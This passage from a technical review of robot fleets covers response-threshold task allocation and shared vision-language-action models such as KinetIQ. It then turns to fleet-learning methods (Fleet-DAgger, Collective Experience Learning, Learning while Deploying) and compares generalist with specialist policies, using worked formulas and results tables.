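where s is the strength of the demand and t is the robot's threshold. At a demand of 5, a robot with a threshold of 2 responds with probability 25/29, or 0.86, and a robot with a threshold of 10 with probability 25/125, or 0.20. If nobody packs, the demand grows. At a demand of 20, the second robot's probability reaches 0.80. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* describes the same process in a colony, where a neglected task becomes more urgent until it draws in workers with higher thresholds.

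Thresholds that change with practice can produce specialists. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcements and division of labour in insect societies*, proposed that doing a task lowers a worker's threshold for it, and not doing it raises the threshold. Suppose two identical robots each have a packing threshold of 5 and the demand is 5, so each responds with probability 0.5. By chance, only one of them packs. If each threshold moves by 1, they become 4 and 6, and the probabilities become 0.61 and 0.41. After two more such rounds, the thresholds are 2 and 8, and the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.28. Packing also reduces the demand, which makes the other robot even less likely to join in. If the demand falls to 3, its probability is only 0.12. Because the packer isn't picking, its threshold for picking rises, and the other robot tends to become the picker.

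So an accident at the start can turn identical robots into specialists, but only in what they usually do. A low threshold makes a robot more likely to pack, but doesn't by itself make it better at packing. If the robot that packed first is the clumsier of the two, the rule reinforces the wrong choice. Engineers could avoid this by lowering a robot's threshold only after it does the task successfully.

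Robots that copy one another can undo this kind of specialisation. In *Social learning in swarm robotics*, Bredeche and Fontbonne (2021) simulated 100 robots that collected objects and passed their control parameters to robots they met. A robot adopted the parameters it received if the sender had collected more objects. The robots started with random parameters, but in the run that the researchers examined closely, all the robots ended up with the same ones. A fleet that uses thresholds would therefore benefit from excluding them from what its robots copy.

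A threshold rule also can't ensure that exactly one robot responds. If two robots have thresholds of 2 and 10 and the demand is 5, exactly one responds 72% of the time, both respond 17%, and neither responds 11%. This matters less in a large group doing many small tasks than at a packing table with room for one arm. The evidence from insects is also mixed. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) concluded that the division of labor in real colonies needs a further explanation.

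In robotics, researchers have used thresholds mostly for simple jobs such as collecting objects. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment by Pini and colleagues in which robots could carry items all the way to a nest or split the journey by leaving them at a store along the way. The group learned whether to split the journey based on how demanding the whole trip was.

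### One model with different instructions

If all the robots run the same vision-language-action model, a manager can change a robot's role by sending it different text. Humanoid, a robot maker in London, introduced a system based on this idea in February 2026, according to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026). The News International's *Humanoid robots learn to work together using the same AI 'brain'* describes the company's video, in which a woman asks a two-legged robot to order cocoa powder and olive oil, and robots on wheeled bases pick up groceries and pack them.

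Humanoid's technical account, *KinetIQ*, divides the system into four layers. The top layer manages the fleet. It tracks which tasks must finish before others can start and assigns each available task to a robot. On each robot, a second layer breaks the task into steps and issues short instructions such as "pick the oil bottle from the shelf". The third layer, a vision-language-action model (VLA), uses each instruction and the camera images to set target positions for parts of the body, such as the hands, 10 times a second. The lowest layer works out how to move the joints to reach those targets, 50 times a second.

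This arrangement lets differently built robots share the VLA, because a target position for a hand doesn't specify whether the robot has legs or wheels. Both types also use the same method to control their arms and torso. Walking needs a separate policy, which only the two-legged robot has. Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ* describes "a single AI model" that can control different bodies, so the phrase fits the VLA better than the whole system.

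In the demonstration, each robot's role still depended on its body. Humanoid uses its wheeled robots for industrial work and its two-legged robot for research into home and service tasks. It published no success rates for the two types swapping jobs, no figures for the fleet's output or how long it takes to reassign a task, and no test of whether data from one body improved performance on the other. The only performance comparison in the technical account is of policies for feeding items into a machine at different speeds. The video is therefore evidence that the system can coordinate two kinds of robot, but not that it does so better than separate systems would.

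A robot can also follow an instruction only if its model already has the skills required. A robot told to wrap a vase may recognise every word but be unable to do it reliably. Humanoid acknowledges that VLAs can't yet perform arbitrary new behaviours without further training, and it trains each behaviour it needs from demonstrations.

### When a robot breaks down

Before another robot can take over a task, the fleet has to detect a problem. A robot may stop sending status messages, or keep moving without making progress. Humanoid's VLA estimates how many steps remain in a task, and if the number stops falling, the robot can try again, change its plan or refer the problem to the fleet manager. The cause matters because switching robots won't help if, for example, a drawer is jammed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a simulated system, COHERENT, that distinguishes between a badly chosen task,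 an unsuitable robot and an action that no robot can carry out. It completed 97.5% of its tasks, compared with 75% when the researchers removed its record of earlier events.

The manager then needs a robot with a suitable body. Titan can lift Hercules's loads, so it could in principle take them over, but Hercules couldn't lift Titan's heaviest ones. A robot without the right gripper might be able to fit one if the designers made the grippers interchangeable. If no suitable robot is available, the work has to wait for a repair, another machine or a person.

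To change roles, a robot needs the right skill as well as a suitable body. A picking robot whose vision-language-action (VLA) model has also learned to pack needs only a new instruction, while one that uses a separately trained policy for each task must first load the packing policy from another robot or a stored copy. Even a small learned correction may not transfer directly between robots with different hands. In Nguyen and colleagues' car factory, a robot finds a wrist position that seats a difficult clip, but engineers have to adapt the correction before robots with other hands can use it.

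Work also takes longer when one robot has to take over from another. In the auction example, the two arms together needed 6 minutes for both jobs. Arm A would need 9 minutes if arm B failed, and arm B would need 18 if arm A failed.

When a robot breaks down, auctions and managers put its tasks back on the list. Humanoid describes its assignments as "soft and reversible", meaning the manager can move a task to another robot without restarting the rest of the work. In simulated humanoid football, a decentralised method reassigned roles in 2.3 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for central coordination, and it kept working when more than half of the messages were lost. With thresholds, nobody has to reassign tasks, because unfinished work builds up until another robot responds. Similarly, some ant foragers can go back to nursing when a colony has too few nurses, according to *Individual experience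 influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance*. But a robot without the right gripper or skill can't take over a task however much work builds up, so a fleet that uses thresholds needs a way to call for help when no suitable robot is left.

A robot that has only lost its connection is harder to deal with. It may still be packing a box when the manager gives the same box to another arm, and the two could collide. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that shared records include how long each piece of information is valid. If an assignment expires after 30 seconds without contact, the disconnected robot can stop by itself, and the manager can wait until then to send a replacement. A wheeled arm can usually stop where it is, but a walking humanoid has to keep its balance and may need to put down what it is carrying first.

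## How a fleet turns its experience into one shared policy

A shared policy makes it easier for robots to swap jobs, and it can also improve through their daily work. In a fleet-learning loop, for example, 20 packing arms would record their attempts, a person or a sensor would mark each attempt as a success or failure, and training on the pooled recordings would produce a new version of the policy for all the arms.

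The arms that Gu and colleagues taught to open a door ran a loop like this in 2016, but they started with no skill. Recent fleets usually start with a VLA that people have already taught the job, and which might succeed four times in five. The aim is to eliminate the remaining failures, which is difficult because the label on a failed attempt contains so little information. Packing a phone into its box takes a robot two to three minutes and thousands of small movements. The label shows that the attempt failed, but not which movement went wrong or what the arm should have done instead.

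People can fill that gap by showing the robot the right movement. Otherwise, the fleet can copy its own successful attempts, or train a second network to predict which movements lead to success.

### Corrections from people

In a method called HG-DAgger, a person watches a robot work and takes control when it is about to make a mistake. The policy then trains on the person's movements. These corrections help because they come from situations that the policy handles badly, which ordinary demonstrations may never include. But if every robot needs a person watching it, a fleet of 100 robots needs 100 people.

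Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, dealt with the case where there are far more robots than helpers. In Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Hoque explains that each robot gives itself a priority score, based on its situation and the current policy. The robots with the highest scores are the most likely to get help. Different versions of the method calculate the score differently, so the researchers needed a way to compare them. For M people and N robots, they used the "return on human effort":

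(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human actions).

If two fleets have the same numbers of people and robots, one that earns a reward of 900 with 99 human actions scores higher on this measure than one that earns 1,000 with 399, because 900/100 is more than 1,000/400. An operator that loses a lot of money on every failure might prefer the second fleet, and would have to include that cost in the reward.

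The researchers compared five versions in simulation, with 100 robots and 10 simulated helpers. They also ran a small physical test with four robot arms in two laboratories about a kilometre apart. The arms pushed cubes to target positions while two people at a third location helped by keyboard. Hoque reports that the trends were similar to those in simulation. The method assumes that all the robots have the same sensors and controls and work in separate places, so it doesn't cover a picker and a packer that share a table.

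People can also add variety to a fleet's data. *OpenBot-Fleet* (2024) distributed 72 cheap wheeled robots, which used smartphones as their cameras and computers, to workers who operated them in homes. Navigation policies trained on the pooled recordings succeeded more than 80% of the time in homes that were not in the training data.

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, January 2026) applied the loop to a VLA that did several jobs, including folding cloth, assembling boxes and restocking groceries. While they worked, the robots sent their experience to a central learner and received new versions of one shared policy. The learner can train the policy with HG-DAgger or reinforcement learning. The paper reports large improvements within hours, and performance that rose almost in proportion to the number of robots. That trend can only hold over a limited range, because success rates can't exceed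 100%.

### Copying the fleet's own successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, a method meant to improve a policy without further corrections. People first teach a VLA the job through demonstrations and HG-DAgger. The robots then work alone, and operators only mark each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back for the next one.

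Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the policy learns to reproduce their movements. The system uses failures to choose which parts of the successes to train on, because drawing on the whole store equally would devote most of the training to steps that already go well.

For example, an arm might be putting the lid on a phone box when the lid topples over. The system takes about three seconds of the recording, stopping a third of a second before the end because the operator may have reacted late. It converts every frame of this clip into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Then it searches each stored success for a similar stretch. It pairs frame i of the failed clip with frame pᵢ of the successful attempt, moving forward through the success one or two frames at a time, and looks for the pairing with the lowest average difference:

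c = (1/M) Σ d(i, pᵢ),

where M is the number of frames in the clip and d measures how much two frames differ. Being able to skip frames lets the system recognise the same action when the successful robot performed it up to twice as slowly.

The system keeps the ten best matches, each from a different attempt and possibly from a different robot, and adds a second of recording before and after each one. These segments show robots that were in nearly the same position and went on to succeed. To make training use them more often, the system gives every one-second movement in the store a weight, w, and updates it after each search:

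new w = 0.88 × old w + overlap,

where overlap is the fraction of the movement that lies inside a matched segment. The chance that training picks a movement is proportional to its weight.

Suppose two movements start with the usual weight of 0.5. One shows a lid going on properly, and the other shows an arm picking up a cable. When a robot topples a lid, only the lid movement matches the failure. The weights become 1.44 and 0.44, so training will use the lid movement more than three times as often as the cable movement. After a second toppled lid, the weights are 2.27 and 0.39, a ratio of nearly six. If lids then stop toppling, the extra weight halves after five or six more searches. The policy never imitates the movements of the robot that failed.

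Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for concentrating on weak points. In their model, a task consists of stages that must all succeed, so the overall success rate is

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)(1 − φ₃)…,

where φₖ is the failure rate at stage k among attempts that get that far. For a very small training step, a successful example of stage k raises J by an amount proportional to φₖ². An example of a stage that fails 20% of the time is then worth 16 times as much as an example of one that fails 5% of the time. The argument assumes that the search really does favour the weak stages. It also assumes that practising one stage doesn't affect the others, which rules out interference.

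### Results with up to 96 robots

The researchers tested the method on five tabletop tasks with two-armed G2 robots made by AgiBot, whose staff took part in the study. They tried each policy 120 times on two G2 robots that had contributed no training data. The last column of the table shows how often six people succeeded when they controlled a robot remotely.

| Task | Training robots | Before fleet learning | After fleet learning | Remote human control |
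|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

On phone packaging, the policy improved from 95 successes in 120 attempts to 118. That gain is far too large to be luck in the testing, whereas the gain on flowers was a single extra success. Testing on excluded robots matters because two robots of the same model can differ in calibration and in how they move. Such tests don't show that the policy would work on another model of robot.

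The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the operators varied so much. On phone packaging, the worst operator succeeded 5 times in 20 and the two best 19 times. Much of the robots' improvement also came from earlier human corrections, which raised the average success rate across the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. The autonomous stage then raised it to 97.3%, removing 86% of the remaining failures, which was probably harder than achieving the earlier gains.

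Yu and colleagues repeated the training with fleets of different sizes. On phone packaging, the success rate was 50.8% with 4 robots, 70.8% with 8, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. Each robot collected experience for the same length of time, so 96 robots gathered about six times as much as 16. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots would do as well if they practised six times as long.

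On each of the five tasks, the smallest fleet tested ended with a worse policy than it started with, although for flowers and T-shirts the drop was only two or three fewer successes in 120 attempts. With two robots, the success rate for phone charging fell from 60% to 40%. The starting policy packaged phones successfully 79.2% of the time, and fleets of 4 and 8 robots both ended below that. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to match its failures. A company with eight robots could run this loop for a day and send them all a worse policy, unless it tested the new version first.

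The results also depend on details of the method. With 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method succeeded 86.7% of the time. Turning off the search and copying all successes equally gave 64.2%, well below the starting policy, though the mathematical model predicts that copying successes equally should help a little. In the model, all successes come from the current policy, while the real store also holds older ones. Success fell to 57.5% without the extra second on each side of a match, to 70.8% when the 0.88 in the weight formula was changed to 0.8, and to 75.0% when new versions were sent out five times as often. Each figure comes from one trained policy, so some of the differences may be luck in training, which testing the same policy 120 times can't reveal.

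The method also had higher success rates than RLT and RECAP, two methods that continued to use human corrections. In RLT, a single robot learns small adjustments to a fixed VLA by reinforcement learning. RECAP trains a network to identify which recorded movements turned out better than expected, then trains the policy to produce movements like those. On phone packaging, RLT had a success rate of 85.0% and RECAP had 75.0%.

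But the methods had very different amounts of data. The robot using RLT practised phone packaging about 40 times, RECAP had about 1,400 recorded attempts, and the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. With 16 robots, Collective Experience Learning had only two more successes than RLT in 120 attempts. So one robot with frequent human help did about as well as 16 robots learning from their own attempts. The fleet's advantage is that it can keep gaining experience without needing more skilled people to correct the robots.

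### Estimating which movements lead to success

Collective Experience Learning uses a failure only to look up successes. Reinforcement learning can also use the failure itself, by lowering the estimated value of the movements that led to it. Wang, Li and colleagues used this approach in May 2026 to train one policy for eight jobs (*Learning while Deploying*).

Four of the jobs were in a mock grocery: restocking a shelf, moving misplaced items, filling a freezer and filling an open cooler. The others, which took three to five minutes each, were making tea, fruit juice and cocktails, and packing shoes. A robot earned a reward of 1 for completing the whole job and 0 otherwise, so it got no immediate sign that it had done a single step correctly, such as filling a teapot.

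To estimate value, Wang and colleagues use almost the same target as Gu and colleagues, a movement's reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, but they calculate the next situation's value differently. One network, the critic, estimates how likely each recorded movement is to lead to success. A second network learns how those estimates are distributed in each kind of situation.

Suppose ten robots have held a teapot at an awkward angle. Seven of them made movements with an estimated value of 0.2, and three made movements with a value of 0.9. The average is 0.41, which suggests that the situation is bad. But three robots found a good way out of it, and the others could learn to do the same. The system therefore uses a high quantile of the distribution, which is the lowest value that at least a fraction τ of the estimates don't exceed. During training on the fleet, it sets

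τ = 0.9 − 0.3H,

within fixed limits, where H measures how spread out the distribution is, from 0 (all the estimates agree) to 1 (every value is equally likely). In the teapot example, H is about 0.12 and τ about 0.87. Only 70% of the estimates are 0.2 or lower, so the quantile is 0.9 and the system treats the situation as promising. If the estimates were scattered widely, τ would be lower and the system more cautious, since some of the high estimates might be mistakes. Because the quantile comes from recorded movements, the system doesn't give a situation credit for movements that nobody has tried.

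Wang and colleagues compared this with an established method that produces a single number, already tilted towards the better movements. On the four long jobs, the average score after fleet training was 0.91 with the distribution and 0.78 with the single number. They say this is because a single number blurs rare successes together with common failures. But in the earlier training on stored data, before the fleet began work, the gain seems to have come from using the spread of the estimates to decide how optimistic to be. At that stage, the distribution with a fixed τ averaged 0.84 over all eight jobs, the same as the single number, and letting τ vary raised the average to 0.88.

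The next step is to change the policy so that it prefers movements with high estimates. It produces each second of movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. The critic can indicate which small changes to the finished movement would raise its value, but passing that signal back through all the refining steps is slow and unstable. Wang and colleagues instead use a technique that converts the signal into a separate correction for each step. Ideally, the new policy π* is related to the original policy π₀ by

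π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / 2),

where π(a | s) is the probability of making movement a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate. If the original policy was equally likely to make two movements with estimates of 0.9 and 0.2, the new one chooses the better movement 59% of the time. That is a small change to one decision, but a four-minute job contains about 240 of them. Tying the new policy to the original also discourages it from drifting towards movements that people never taught it.

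The team started with 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were demonstrations, and most of the rest came from people deliberately exploring ways to fail. Then 16 two-armed AgiBot G1 robots worked for four hours and produced about 60 hours of new experience. People could take over when a robot needed help, and their corrections went into the same data store.

| Method | Grocery jobs | Long jobs | All eight |
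|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before fleet training | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after fleet training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues describe the final 0.95 as an average success rate, but only the grocery scores measure completed jobs. For the long jobs, human evaluators gave each step 1 for success, 0.5 for a success that was flawed or took a second try, and 0 for failure. A robot that did seven of eight steps perfectly but failed the last one, serving the tea, would score 0.875.

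The last two rows are the best evidence for the fleet loop, because the learning method stayed nearly the same and four hours of work by the fleet raised the score on long jobs from 0.79 to 0.91. HG-DAgger had about as much new experience and scored 0.73, but it can't use recordings of failures, so its lower score reflects both a different method and less usable data.

### Running the loop all day

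A fleet has to keep learning when some of its robots break down. The 96-robot phone-packaging run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch. On average, a fault interrupted one or more robots every 22 minutes, and 22 robots had at least one fault. Many faults happened because computers ran out of memory or lost their network connection, while others involved batteries, joints or sensors.

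When a robot failed, the software restarted only that robot's program and discarded its unfinished attempt, while the other robots carried on. It also discarded any command that the central servers had calculated before the restart, because the robot might have moved since then. Faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's working time. Yu and colleagues estimated from the day's records that the robots would have completed 86% as many attempts if every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, and only 33% as many if each update had waited for every robot to finish an attempt.

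Human work took up much more of the robots' time than faults did. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, and someone had to label each one and put the phone, charger, cable and other items back. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment, partly because the others were waiting for a reset. Labelling and tidying take less skill than steering a robot through a difficult movement, and one person can look after several robots. But the work still grows with the fleet, and a wrong label can put a failed attempt among the examples to copy. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research by Ghasemipour and colleagues in which robots detected their own successes by predicting how many steps remained. This could reduce the labelling, but a person or machine would still have to reset the table. A robot doing paid work in a warehouse has less need for resets,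 because nobody has to unpack one order before the next arrives.

Pooling experience also requires a fast network. A recording of one phone-packaging attempt takes up about 1.58 gigabytes, so the 9,834 attempts would total roughly 15 terabytes, an average of 5 gigabits per second over the working day. The researchers had a dedicated link with six times that capacity. They also ran the policy on central servers, so the robots could not work without the link. Most command deliveries took between 200 and 250 milliseconds, a delay that robots standing at a table can tolerate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a walking humanoid needs its balance control on board, although its training and policy updates can tolerate network delays.

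In a run with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues measured a median of 41 seconds for a finished attempt to reach the training computers and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach a robot. They froze the policy's backbone during fleet training and trained only the part that produces movements, which has about 300 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, an update containing only that part could be as small as 0.6 gigabytes. Both teams measured delays on their own networks, but neither tested how much the robots would learn over a slower connection, such as one in a home.

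### One policy for one job, or one for eight

Yu and colleagues call their approach collective, but robots shared experience only with others doing the same job. Each task had a separate policy with its own store of successes. All 96 robots in the largest fleet packaged phones, and the robots that arranged flowers learned nothing from them. The five policies had only their original pretrained VLA in common. The study shows that many robots doing the same job can produce a better specialist policy, but it didn't test whether specialists in different jobs would benefit from one another's practice.

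Wang and colleagues trained one policy on recordings from robots doing eight jobs. Three robots made tea, while others packed shoes or filled freezers. No job's score fell during fleet training, so there was no sign of serious interference between the jobs. But the researchers didn't train a separate policy for each job as a comparison, or remove one job's recordings to see whether the policy got worse at the others. The tea-making robots may therefore have improved partly because of the shoe-packing recordings, or only because of their own practice.

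The two studies used different jobs, robots, starting policies and scoring rules, so we can't conclude from the 98.3% and 0.95 results that specialist policies are better. The phone-packaging fleet also spent about 660 robot-hours on one job, while the other fleet divided about 60 robot-hours among eight.

A warehouse operator that used separate policies would have to run training for each job. With a single policy, it would have to check every job after every update, in case training on one job had made the policy worse at another.

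The evidence for both designs comes from a small group of developers. AgiBot employees worked on both *SOP* and *Learning while Deploying*, which used the company's robots, and many of the same researchers worked on both. Each of the two larger studies used a single model of robot, so neither tested sharing between different kinds of robot. All three projects found that a fleet can improve a VLA within hours, but this finding would be more convincing if it came from unrelated groups with different hardware.

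## What one shared model gains and loses by learning many jobs and many bodies

Unlike Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, several projects from 2025 and 2026 compared shared policies with separate specialists, some across different jobs and others across different robot bodies. The shared policy did worse in most of the projects and better in a few. Part of the reason is what happens during a single step of training.

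### How training on one task changes another

Training changes a policy's parameters in small steps. For each task, engineers can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the parameters should move to improve that task fastest. Suppose a policy has only two parameters, and its gradients are

picking: g₁ = (1, 0.2)

packing: g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6).

Raising the first parameter improves picking and harms packing. Raising the second improves both.

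For a small step, the improvement in a task is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A step along g₁ improves picking by 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04 units, and a step along g₂ improves packing by 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 unit. A policy that learns both jobs at once takes a step along the sum of the gradients, (0.2, 0.8), which improves picking by 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 units and packing by −0.16 + 0.48 = 0.32 units. Each task therefore improves about a third as much as it would from a step taken for it alone, which is a mild form of interference.

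If the packing gradient were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the joint step would be (1.8, 0.8). Picking would improve by 1.96 and packing by 1.92, nearly twice as much as with separate steps. This is transfer, where practice at one task improves another. In general, a joint step improves picking by

g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂,

where the first term is what picking gains from its own practice and the second is what it gains or loses from the packing practice. If the second term is negative and larger than the first, the joint step makes picking worse.

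A technique called gradient surgery can reduce such conflicts by removing from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other's. In the first example, this would let each task improve at about 56% of the rate it would reach if trained alone, instead of a third. Real policies have far more than two parameters, so two tasks can often improve through different ones. Gradients also change after every step, so tasks that conflict early in training may still both be learned well, but later. A comparison between a shared policy and a specialist can therefore depend on when the researchers stop training.

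### Forgetting one job while learning another

Suppose a robot has moved permanently to the shelves, so the operator trains a finished shared policy only on picking. With the original gradients, each step improves picking by 1.04 units and changes packing by g₁·g₂ = −0.68. The training no longer includes packing data to correct this loss. If the gradients stayed the same, ten steps of picking practice would undo almost seven steps of packing practice. Researchers call this forgetting, and it is interference between tasks that the policy learns one after the other.

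*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in π0.5, a general-purpose VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In simulated homes, the policy had to pick up whichever object the instruction named. It succeeded about 30% of the time on the training tasks before further practice. The researchers then ran ten rounds of practice and training, with 20 attempts at each task per round.

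In one test, the policy practised 64 tasks (eight objects in eight scenes each) and learned by copying its successful attempts. Training the whole VLA gave success rates more than 12 points higher, on the practised tasks and in new scenes, than training only the part that produces movements. But on objects that were not in the practice, training the whole VLA lowered the policy's success rate by 10.6 points from where it started, while training only the movement part lowered it by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues had also frozen the backbone while their fleet learned, and this result suggests that doing so may have protected older skills but slowed gains on new ones.

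Narrow practice did more damage. After practising a single task, robots generally got worse at lifting other objects, even with a method that never changes the policy. In this method, the policy proposes 32 movements, and the robot makes the one that a critic trained on the practice scores highest. Compared with using no critic, the robot did worse on new objects when the critic was trained on only one or four objects, and better when it was trained on eight. A critic trained only on boxes can presumably pick a poor movement for a fork even when the policy has also proposed good ones. The operator can restore the old behaviour by switching the critic off.

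With much broader practice, robots improved instead of forgetting. After training on up to 144 tasks, methods that used a critic raised success by as much as 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points on new objects. The largest gains came from training the policy itself to produce movements that the critic rated highly. But after 144 tasks, this method lifted wine bottles, which were not in the practice, only 12% of the time, far less often than the original policy. Choosing among 32 proposals from the unchanged policy succeeded 44% of the time. A warehouse that judged the update by its average score would deploy it despite its worse performance on wine bottles.

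### Specialists and generalists on different tasks

Korniak and colleagues also compared shared policies with specialists that each trained on one task. The specialists did slightly better on average on the tasks they had practised, but the shared policy took less computing to train. With the method that chooses among 32 movements, one run over 16 tasks used 2.9 times fewer training steps than 16 separate runs and achieved about the same improvement. The robots made as many attempts in both cases, so sharing did not save robot time.

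The specialists' lead was wider on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that have much less in common. With 64 LIBERO tasks, the critic hardly improved on the starting policy, and none of the training helped with new tasks. The researchers also found that critics that predict a distribution of outcomes performed poorly with many tasks, perhaps because the spread of outcomes differs so much between tasks. But Wang and colleagues got better results on their eight real jobs by predicting a distribution than by predicting a single number, so it is still unclear which kind of critic is best for a shared policy.

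Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RynnBrain 1.1*, found a result in the other direction when they tested policies on real robots. The policies were built on a family of vision-language models from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. For three of the jobs, they directly compared separate policies with one policy trained on data from several jobs and robots. A two-armed Astribot S1 had to sprinkle petals from a container and pour wine into a glass, and a pair of Tianji arms with five-fingered Wuji hands had to pick up spatulas. Each policy made 20 attempts at each job.

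| Job | Separate policies | One joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkling petals | 85% | 85% |
| Pouring wine | 80% | 95% |
| Picking up spatulas | 95% | 95% |
| Average | 86.67% | 91.67% |

The whole gain comes from three extra successes at pouring wine. If the two policies were equally good at pouring, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in three. Li and colleagues also scored the steps within each job, and on those scores the joint policy gained nine points on wine and about one on petals, but lost almost two on spatulas. They fairly conclude that joint training caused no obvious interference. Their suggestion that robots with different bodies can learn from each other needs more evidence, because the joint policy learned from other jobs and other bodies at the same time. It might have improved at pouring wine because the same robot also practised tipping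 out petals.

The starting model mattered much more than joint training. When the team trained separate policies in the same way but started from Qwen, the general-purpose model RynnBrain was built from, the average fell from 86.67% to 60%. RynnBrain had already learned from large collections of robot images and plans, so even the "separate" policies had a great deal in common. Comparing them with the jointly trained policy therefore shows only the additional gain from sharing the final stage of training.

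### A common format for different bodies

A policy can learn from two bodies only if its training data describe their movements in a compatible way. RoboEarth solved this with hand-written commands such as Grasp, and KinetIQ uses target positions for the hands. For learned policies, the problem comes from the training data. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collection of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, gave researchers far more training data than one laboratory could record. But *Being-H0.5* (2026), by the BeingBeyond team, points out that pooled collections like this mix different bodies, data formats and levels of labelling. If the third number in a command bends one robot's elbow and turns another's wrist, training on both gives the policy contradictory examples.

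One solution is to give each robot its own output layer, but then the robots don't share what that layer learns. The newer approach is to use one long list of outputs in which every entry has a fixed meaning. Li and colleagues use 81 entries: 14 for the joints of two arms, 18 for the positions and orientations of the hands, 2 for grippers, 40 for the joints of fingered hands, 4 for the torso and 3 for the head. Each robot has a mask that marks which entries it uses, and training ignores errors in the others. The Astribot uses 23 entries and the Tianji-Wuji system uses 54.

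The only positions those two robots share are the 14 for the arm joints, so practice on the Astribot can't directly correct the fingers of the Wuji hand. Anything else the robots learn from each other has to pass through the layers that process images and instructions. Those layers might learn, for example, where people usually hold a spatula.

*Being-H0.5* also includes positions for human hands in its list, so the policy could learn from 16,000 hours of video of people as well as 14,000 hours of recordings from 30 kinds of robot. Small adjustable parts of the network belong to particular positions in the list, and when one robot trains, only the parts for its positions change. Two robots with the same arm but different hands therefore share what they learn about the arm and keep their hand skills separate.

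The format has to cover timing too. A policy usually issues a short sequence of movements, and the robot carries out one sequence while the computer works out the next. If that takes a tenth of a second, a robot that accepts 20 commands a second will have made two more movements, and one that accepts 50 will have made five. *Being-H0.5* trains the policy with a different delay for each robot and locks the movements the robot will already have made. Without this, the new sequence could start from a position the arm has already left, making the arm jerk.

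### Specialists and generalists on different bodies

The BeingBeyond team tested its model on five robots, from a six-joint arm with a gripper to a humanoid upper body with 31 joints. It compared specialist policies, each trained for one robot but possibly for several jobs, with one generalist policy trained on all the jobs of all the robots. The person who scored each attempt did not know which policy was running. The generalist did slightly worse than the specialists in three of the four job categories and was occasionally ahead.

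The team then compared policies on two simulated benchmarks, training one specialist on each and a single generalist on both for twice as long. On LIBERO, the specialist succeeded 98.9% of the time and the generalist 97.6%. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 kitchen tasks, the specialist succeeded 53.9% of the time and the generalist 53.3%. The differences were larger for some types of RoboCasa task. The generalist did better than the specialist at picking things up and putting them down (40% against 36%), but worse on tasks that involved neither this nor opening or closing doors and drawers (52% against 57.6%).

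The generalist could also control a robot in jobs that the robot had never practised. The humanoid sometimes managed to turn over and scan a parcel, open a drawer or stack blocks, although only other robots had demonstrated these jobs. It succeeded less often and moved less precisely than in its own jobs. It seems to have learned the order of the steps from the other robots, but not the exact movements.

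A second project built on the same model got much worse results from pooling, at least at first. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same robots on 12 jobs, with each policy making 20 attempts at each job. With ordinary training, policies trained for one robot succeeded in 146 of 240 attempts, while a policy trained on all three robots and both simulated benchmarks succeeded in 120. The success rate fell on every job, by 10 or 15 percentage points.

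The researchers suspected that some recordings did more harm than others. A hesitant demonstration may teach little, and a movement that works for one body may mislead another. Their method, posterior-transition reweighting, gives each short stretch of movement a weight based on whether its result is recognisable. A small network receives the situation and the movement, then tries to pick the camera image that really followed from a pool that also contains images from other recordings. If it gives the right image a probability p, and the pool has n images, the movement's weight is

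w = (p × n)^(1/β),

limited to between 0.25 and 4. The number β controls how strongly the weights differ and starts at 1.5.

Suppose the pool has 100 images. A network that guesses at random gives the right one a probability of 1%, so the weight is 1 and the movement counts as usual. If a robot closes a drawer and the network gives the right image a probability of 5%, the weight rises to about 2.9. If a robot hovers over a table and that probability is 0.2%, the weight falls to about 0.34. The policy still learns by copying movements, but those with a distinctive result count for more.

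| Test | Training | One policy per source | One policy for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 real jobs | Ordinary | 60.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 real jobs | Reweighted | 67.1% | 63.8% |
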